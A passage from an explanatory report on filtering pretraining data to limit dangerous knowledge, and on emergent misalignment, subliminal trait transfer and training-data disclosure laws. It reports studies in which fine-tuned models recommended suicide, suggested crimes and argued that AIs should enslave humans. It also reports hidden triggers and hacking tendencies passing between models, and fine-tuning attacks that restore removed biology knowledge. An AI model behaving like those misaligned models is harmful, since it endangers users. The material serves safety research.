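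Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has practised predicting from words it hasn't. That is easier than judging whether a familiar word is part of an insult, which would explain why researchers who filter toxic text report the opposite result. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

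### Making the ignorance last longer

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers it takes to restore the missing knowledge. In their largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a suppression method that pushes the model's internal representation of the subject towards random values. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU. The 7,000-fold slowdown is a separate measurement, and it does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge.

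Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer can do better by combining filtering with suppression during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on some of the removed documents, adjusting the model so that it predicted them worse. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

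| Method | Tokens of medical papers needed to catch up with an unfiltered model | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU after training | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppressing dangerous knowledge during pretraining made that knowledge 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, with only slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The advantage was just threefold at 113 million parameters, so it appears to grow with model size.

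Even so, two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model can partly do this by learning the style of such papers, whereas answering questions requires facts. After a longer attack, their suppressed model still lagged behind the document-filtered model on medical questions, but it was no worse than the one with token removal.

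Other researchers prefer to keep the text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers what a model learns about biology into a designated set of its parameters, which the developer can then delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other subjects than two document filters caused, and it worked better when articles were mislabelled. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless science share too many words and ideas to be separated cleanly. Its method puts a special token before each hazardous sentence, much like Korbak and colleagues' tags, so that the model learns the content along with a warning. This may suit a company that controls access to its model, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

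### What the large developers do

Anthropic has published the most detailed experiment by a leading developer. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in order to remove it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, with an F1 of 96%. To save computation, they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which reached 94%.

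They also tried the two in sequence, as in the two-stage filters described earlier. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues had written their test documents with a language model, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from those documents. Developers should therefore be wary of choosing a filter by its score on synthetic examples.

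The chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell by 2.9 points from 8.7. Even without filtering, the model did not do much better than chance, so the experiment is modest evidence of how the filter would affect a more knowledgeable model. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The team did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

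OpenAI used such filters to remove some harmful data on these weapons during the pretraining of a released model, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues add that the company reused its filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

OpenAI's researchers then tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the wrong hands. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, search the web and solve biology problems, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. The retrained model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on three of their four main biology tests and one point higher on the fourth.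 OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what people could already download. This was a reasonable basis for releasing one model in August 2025 but a weaker one for a general policy, because each release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next.

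The filtering seems to have contributed little to this outcome. After the same training against refusals, the filtered model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount of biology text. Casper and colleagues count this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document containing the targeted knowledge. If a fact appears in 40 documents, a model trained on 20 of them will probably still learn it.

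It is hard to tell what other developers do. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". *Beam Model Technical Report*, on Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam, describes filters for pornography and for harmful content in general, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. So as of November 2026, at least one well-resourced developer had not yet added that kind of filter.

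### The cost to biology and medicine

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted about 35 million documents, or 8.42% of the corpus, and most of them were probably harmless. If the team had removed only the flagged documents that its classifier rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, it would have deleted 0.94% of the corpus. By the classifier's scores, almost nine in ten of the deleted documents were more likely harmless than not.

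O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they are open about the result. When they read a random sample of what even the weak filter had removed from midtraining, they found:

- a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B
- a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short
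- a programmer's question about how to protect software from copying

Losing the medical papers matters far more than losing the basketball tournament, because a model trained on little text about hepatitis will be less useful to doctors, patients and vaccine researchers. Benchmark scores would barely change. O'Brien and colleagues class only four of the 57 subjects in MMLU as closely related to biology, so a serious loss in virology could have little effect on the average.

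Filtering does the most damage to knowledge closest to the subject being removed. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other sciences. A more precise filter would reduce this damage, but not where a vaccine developer and an attacker need the same facts. Casper and colleagues see the same difficulty in computer security, where defenders have to understand attacks.

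A company that controls access to its model can offer a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to people it has vetted. Rathi and Radford think this would be affordable, because the developer could start from the filtered model and train the missing subject back in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model that can look up the sensitive material in a database. Neither option works when the weights are public, since everyone downloads the same file. A hospital that wanted the missing virology would have to restore it by fine-tuning, which becomes more expensive as the safeguard gets better at resisting attackers.

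## When filtered data still produce an unsafe model

Removing text on a dangerous subject makes a model safe only if several other things are also true. Written out in full, the argument for filtering as a safety measure has five premises:

1. To help someone do serious harm, a model needs knowledge that it learns from data.
2. Developers can recognise the texts that contain this knowledge.
3. The model can't reconstruct the knowledge from the texts that remain.
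4. Nobody can supply the knowledge after training.
5. Models behave badly only because they have read bad text.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, a filtered model can't help with, for example, a biological weapon. The broader claim that clean data produce a well-behaved model requires premise 5. All five premises have exceptions, some of which matter much more than others.

### Harm without specialist knowledge

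A language model can do plenty of harm without specialist knowledge, and filtering specialist facts out of its training data does not prevent that harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request, after removing examples of refusals from its post-training data. This model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject.

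The argument therefore applies at best to a few technical subjects, such as biology and chemistry.

### How many copies of a fact get through

Suppose 40 documents contain a dangerous fact and a filter has a recall of 95%. On average, two of the documents will get through, and if the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With a recall of 99%, the chance is about 67%. If ten of the documents are in languages that the filter's word list doesn't cover, all ten will stay in the corpus, however well the filter works in English. Casper and colleagues list the number of languages on the web among the main obstacles to filtering, and add that developers may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run.

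Rathi and Radford's best token classifier for medical text already disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its decisions at random would raise that to about 19%. In their test with flipped labels, the first few errors did the most damage.

A model can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Their classifier detects words about medicine, which are not necessarily the words a model learns medicine from, so it may miss some influential text.

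Researchers don't yet know whether larger models will learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Labelling may also get harder as models improve. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling.

### Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

A corpus might mention a city only by a code name. One document gives its distance from Madrid, another its distance from Berlin, and a third its distance from Rome. Each distance alone places the city somewhere on a circle. Two circles cross at no more than two points, and the third distance usually identifies the right one. A filter that examines one document at a time would find nothing to remove.

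*Connecting the Dots* (2024) set up tests of this kind. The researchers chose a hidden value *z*, generated training documents that depended on *z* without stating it, and fine-tuned a model on them. They then asked questions that the model could answer well only if it had worked out *z*. The questions looked different from the training documents, none of which appeared in the prompt. Some asked for *z* directly, for example by requesting the code of a function. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises the result as showing that language models can infer a hidden value from implicit evidence spread across their training data.

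Combining separate facts appears to be harder. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models that had learned two facts could derive a third that follows from them. The researchers also placed the two facts side by side in training and added worked examples of the inference. They concluded that the models' ability to make such inferences is limited.

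A laboratory method is more like a long chain of separate facts than a city whose location can be worked out from many known distances, so it should be difficult for a model to reconstruct. The results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are consistent with this, since training on ordinary biology did not raise their scores above chance when the test on dangerous biology scored each answer separately. But those models were small, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter.

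### Giving a filtered model the missing text

People can later give a model the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the hazardous collection. They tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With it, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Someone could therefore use a search engine to supply a filtered model with the missing knowledge.

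O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person with the same search engine could read the source without it. This is a good answer for their own test. They had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so the test measures reading comprehension, not expertise.

The reply is weaker when the model is more capable than its user. Such a model might find the ten relevant papers among thousands, notice that two of them disagree, and explain why an experiment failed. How much it can do with supplied text depends on its general ability, which a good filter is meant to preserve. So this gap probably widens as models improve, even if filters remove facts just as well.

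### Broad misconduct from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues reproduced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick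 ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

The effect can occur even when no one writes bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The grader supplied only a number, but the model still became misaligned in several fields.

Other researchers have found the effect in many open-weight models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates were 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

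In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. The creators of the data had already removed every answer that was overtly harmful or that a safety classifier flagged. The trained models still gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on good answers.

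Insecure code and wrong medical advice can be considered bad text, so in a sense they fit the premise behind filtering. To remove them, however, a filter would have to judge whether code is secure and whether advice is correct, which is much harder than recognising abuse or a discussion of weapons.

### Where the misconduct comes from

Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters in pretraining, including unpleasant ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens one of them. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona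 Subspace* (2026) describes a similar test, in which blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

If the villains come from pretraining, a developer might try filtering them out. Vetter and colleagues looked for the text responsible by ranking a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and cynical opinion pieces. But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the team cleaned them up and formatted them as answers to questions. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent a third of the time.

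A language model also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and training on these produced rates of up to about 11%, with little incoherence. Answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect. The subject therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about model-written text, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

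The direct test would be to pretrain a model without texts that contain villains, but the team could not afford it. Experiments that removed texts about AI were the nearest substitute, and their results conflicted. Filtering out villains would also remove a good deal of literature.

### When emergent misalignment fails to appear

Diluting the bad data can prevent the effect. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, but only at 75% for code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. These thresholds come from a few models and a few kinds of data, so they are not safe limits.

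Wang and colleagues also found the damage easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the code-trained model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misconduct did not fully return to their original levels.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that changing the judge or scoring threshold substantially changes the rate of misalignment found in the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes the cause of the misalignment as still contested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This supports the idea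 that the tendency towards misalignment exists before that training, though prediction alone can't show what causes it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Checking every training example for errors would still not be enough if data can carry a trait that no reader could find. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

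1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", although nothing it trained on mentions animals.

Later experiments found the same effect with data other than numbers and traits other than animal preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teacher models paraphrase ordinary text and kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger,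 better letter counting and a tendency to hack in an agent task can also pass from teacher to student, but that the effect is sensitive to the precise set-up.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. It depends on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights *W*₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

The rank *r* limits how many numbers are trained for the addition, and α scales the addition. If *W*₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 0.4% as many numbers as *W*₀ contains. In the tests, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

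It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat. These are results for a student whose teacher loved wolves, trained at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT:

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| The same ChatGPT prompt | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| A prompt that calls it Qwen | 0.9% |

Before any training, the rate was 8.9%.

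The teacher and student models may also have to be closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction. Qwen students trained on data from an Olmo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Qwen without this training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts much of this. The researchers found transfer without LoRA between small base models that differed in their starting weights, training corpus, size or architecture. In some models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried much of the signal. Their smallest models had 160 million parameters and no chat training, whereas Nief and colleagues mostly used chat models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so both sets of results may be right for the models tested.

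The disagreement matters for pretraining. If the effect needs LoRA, it mainly concerns people who adapt finished models with little compute. If it doesn't, it could also occur through the model-written text that developers add in midtraining, which made up more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining data. Microsoft AI's rule against model-written text in pretraining would prevent this at that stage either way.

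### Toxic text that made a model easier to detoxify

Toxic text can even be useful in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity whenever it generates text.

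The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one test, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
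| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. With steering, the benefit was largest when 4chan text made up 10% of the data and shrank at higher proportions.

Li and colleagues explain this through entanglement. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions *v* for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

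*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* has length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech. In a toy network, a concept that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model trained on more abuse may therefore represent it more distinctly, letting a developer suppress it with less damage to other concepts.

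Weak steering is the most persuasive result, because it barely raised the model's loss. The steering that produced the score of 2.6 raised loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.63, or nearly 1.9. Li and colleagues also report that attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts that gap could be chance.

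These small models were trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, so the 10% figure should not be taken as a recommendation for other models. The method is also better suited to companies that keep their model's weights private, because anyone who downloads published weights can switch off the steering and use the more toxic model underneath. Still, the result adds to the case against removing all toxic text, alongside the fact that toxicity filters also delete harmless writing by and about minorities.

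### Knowledge, recognition and disposition

A model needs examples of abuse to tell an insult from a joke between friends, because insults mostly consist of familiar words. Unfamiliar words are easy to spot. This difference may explain why models trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions well in Rathi and Radford's study, a finding that seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result. Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier could tell medical words from others almost as well using the filtered models' internal activity as using an ordinary model's.

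It helps to separate what a model knows, what it can recognise and what it tends to do:

| | Example | Likely effect of removing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How to carry out a laboratory method | The model loses it, if the filter catches nearly every copy |
| Recognition | Telling a dangerous request from a harmless one | Little loss if the whole subject is unfamiliar; a real loss if the difference lies in context |
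| Disposition | Whether the model helps, refuses or deceives | Unpredictable, because later training on other subjects can change it |

Developers should test what a model knows separately from how it behaves. A low score on a biology test is no evidence that the model will behave well, and a model that politely refuses a question may still know the answer.

### What filtering needs beside it

Glarou and Jaggi see their method of suppression during pretraining as a complement to filtering, for use against documents that the filter misses. Those documents remain in ordinary training and teach the model the forbidden subject. Suppression works against that, but a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both training objectives and keep the knowledge, so the developer still needs to filter.

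O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to their filtered models made them much worse at answering from an abstract supplied by the user. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than filtering alone. A company that runs its own model can also monitor requests and answers. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitor more text to check.

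Fine-tuning data need checks for correctness as well as for dangerous content. Wang and colleagues advise developers to focus on data used near the end of training. Monitoring a model's internal features can also help. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the ordinary test detected no misconduct at that level.

Inspecting content is unlikely to reveal a trait hidden in numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each piece of training text and testing that model for bad traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and blocked hidden traits without harming performance on the intended task. The tests used preferences for animals, so the method's value against a trait like deception is still uncertain.

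These additions help least in models that anyone can download and alter, which is where filtering matters most. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous papers and also put the relevant abstract in the prompt, every combination of defences failed. A developer considering publishing a model's weights should therefore run that combined attack first and decide based on what the model can do afterwards.

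## What developers disclose about their training data

A model's developer can inspect the corpus, rerun the filter and attack the finished model. Everyone else mostly has to rely on what the developer publishes.

### Four facts that make a claim checkable

Suppose a company writes that it removed personal data from its training corpus. To judge whether Dr Keller's phone number is likely to be gone, an outsider would need to know:

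- **The definition.** If "personal data" means emails and IP addresses, her number is still there.
- **The tool and its threshold.** A pattern and a trained detector miss different things.
- **The share removed.** A low figure can mean a clean corpus or a poor detector, so it isn't enough alone.
- **A test of what remained.** Someone has to look for personal details in the text that the detector passed.

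The test takes the most work, because personal details are rare in that text. A developer can sample flagged and unflagged pages at different rates, then weight each page by the number it stands for. Suppose a detector flags 1 million of 100 million pages. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged pages and find personal details on 900, then read 10,000 unflagged pages and find them on 10. Each flagged page stands for 1,000 others and each unflagged page for 9,900, so the estimated recall is

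(900 × 1,000) / (900 × 1,000 + 10 × 9,900) ≈ 90%

The estimate rests on only ten misses, so the true figure could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. But reviewers who read only the flagged pages would learn nothing about recall.

### Two descriptions from 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a detector for pages where text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. The detector had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%. For blank pages, the figures were 98.2% and 96.5%. The report also gives the number of tokens left after each web filter. Simple rules, for example, removed 68.3% of the English web text that remained after deduplication.

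Reflection AI gives figures for how reliably it detects blank pages, but none for personal data such as phone numbers. The safety chapter has sections on biological weapons, prompt injection and child safety, but none on whether the model reveals personal details.

OpenAI discloses even less in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. Only one sentence, which appears twice, covers the removal of personal data: "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data." This would be true however little personal information the company removed.

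The *Deep Ignorance* experiment shows that a developer can report much more, although its filter targeted dangerous biology:

| | Beam, personal data | GPT-6 Astra, personal data | O'Brien and colleagues, dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Sensitive" PII and "unnecessary" categories, not listed | "Personal information", not defined | Six listed topics, with a set of papers as a proxy |
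| Tool and threshold | "Automated filtering" | "Advanced" filtering | Word list and classifier, with published code |
| Share removed | Missing | Missing | 8.42% of pretraining documents under the strong filter |
| Test of what remained | Missing | Missing | Models trained with and without the filter, then compared |

Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, complain that model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model) often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took. As a result, they could not precisely compare OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data with experiments in which filtering worked.

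### Open corpora and written documentation

Anyone can download the data behind Olmo 3 or *Deep Ignorance* and search it for a name, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-6 Astra. The studies of dialect in C4 and identity documents in CommonPool were possible only because outsiders could get the data.

Written documentation is the usual substitute. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, lists of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and whether it could identify people. That year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which also describe the speakers and the people who labelled the text. The question about speakers is mostly unanswerable for a web crawl. Neither standard calls for an estimate of what a filter missed.

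Measures of how many developers document their work are crude. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. That figure includes poor cards, and the cards document models rather than datasets. For the leading companies, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found training data to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire it.

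Orr doubts that more detail would help much, because developers build datasets through improvised decisions and afterwards describe them as a tidy sequence. This hides the reasons and makes the decisions hard to contest. The criticism is fair. For example, because the Apertus team gave its reason for not redacting mathematics and code, a critic can dispute it by testing a detector that gives fewer false alarms. But measurements are still needed, since a filter chosen for good reasons may not work.

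### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, companies that place a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Open-source developers are not exempt. Among other things, a developer must:

- choose one of three size bands for each kind of data (the top band for text is over 10 trillion tokens)
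- name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind
- list the top 10% of crawled web domains by amount of content, or fewer for a small company
- disclose whether it trained on its users' data or on model-written text
- describe in general terms how it removed illegal content

The form has no field for removing personal data. Developers need to describe demographic features of the data only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. The field on illegal content would probably not cover a filter for dangerous biology, because the papers such a filter removes are legal. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning redaction, bias correction or safety filtering.

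In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from Microsoft and other developers against 242 criteria. Apertus came first, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A document on Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been intended as an official summary, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered the form's question about crawled data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades measure how well developers filled in the form, so Apertus could get an A even though its developers left names and phone numbers in the training data.

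OpenAI has since published summaries, including *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), whose first versions are dated 29 and 30 July, just before enforcement began on 2 August. In the field for domain names, the GPT-6 Astra summary lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The form calls for a list of actual names, but the Commission's notice also describes this as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which partly supports OpenAI's approach.

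The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether a company has filled in the form properly but does not check whether a particular text is in the corpus. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026 and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

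The AI Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they cleaned and filtered the data and, where applicable, how they looked for biases. This is much closer to what someone checking the data needs, but the public can't see it. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out one way to meet this duty in its transparency chapter and covers opt-outs by rightsholders in its copyright chapter. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, xAI signed only the chapter on security. Companies that don't sign must meet the same legal duties in another way.

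### California's law

California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including whether the data contain personal information and whether the developer cleaned the data, and why.

| | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | California summary |
|---|---|---|---|
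| Who can read it? | Everyone | The AI Office, on request | Everyone |
| Personal data | Use of users' data; nothing on removal | Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Whether the data include any |
| Bias | Demographic features, if readily available | Methods to detect identifiable biases | Nothing |
| Filtering | General measures against illegal content | Methods of cleaning and filtering | Whether and why |

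The law requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, but it uses the definition in California's privacy act, which exempts public information, so a developer could perhaps answer "no" about a corpus full of names from public web pages.

OpenAI acknowledges that its data may include personal information. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs and doesn't explain how the company reduces such information or by how much. The company writes there that it began collecting data in about 2018, yet its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may reflect pages that someone else had collected, but an outsider can't tell. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California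 Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first filing as similarly general.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises its case: the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which it has more freedom to regulate. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for the company could undermine other transparency laws too.

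### The case for secrecy

xAI calls the law a "roadmap" for competitors, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In its appeal, the company argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that companies already control what the public knows about these systems, and that disclosure would help people make informed choices.

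The worry that disclosure would help rivals seems reasonable for a list of unusual sources, but it is weak for the four facts about a privacy filter. Learning that a competitor's detector misses 10% of phone numbers doesn't help anyone build a better model. Reflection AI has published figures on its quality filters that look far more useful to a rival.

Copyright is probably a stronger motive for disclosing little. Orr argues that lawsuits have given companies a reason to be vague, since a list of sources can become evidence against them. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a representative of OpenAI urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The legal risk helps explain why developers disclose little, but it is a weaker justification for doing so, because one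 stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

Privacy is the best argument against publishing a whole corpus. Anyone could search it for Dr Keller's number or the nurse's posts, even after the original pages had gone, and nobody could recall the copies. Publishing the redaction software alongside the raw text would make this worse, since anyone could use it to find the personal details. Secrecy arguably does little for people whose pages are in Common Crawl, which is already public, but the same isn't true for licensed archives or users' chats.

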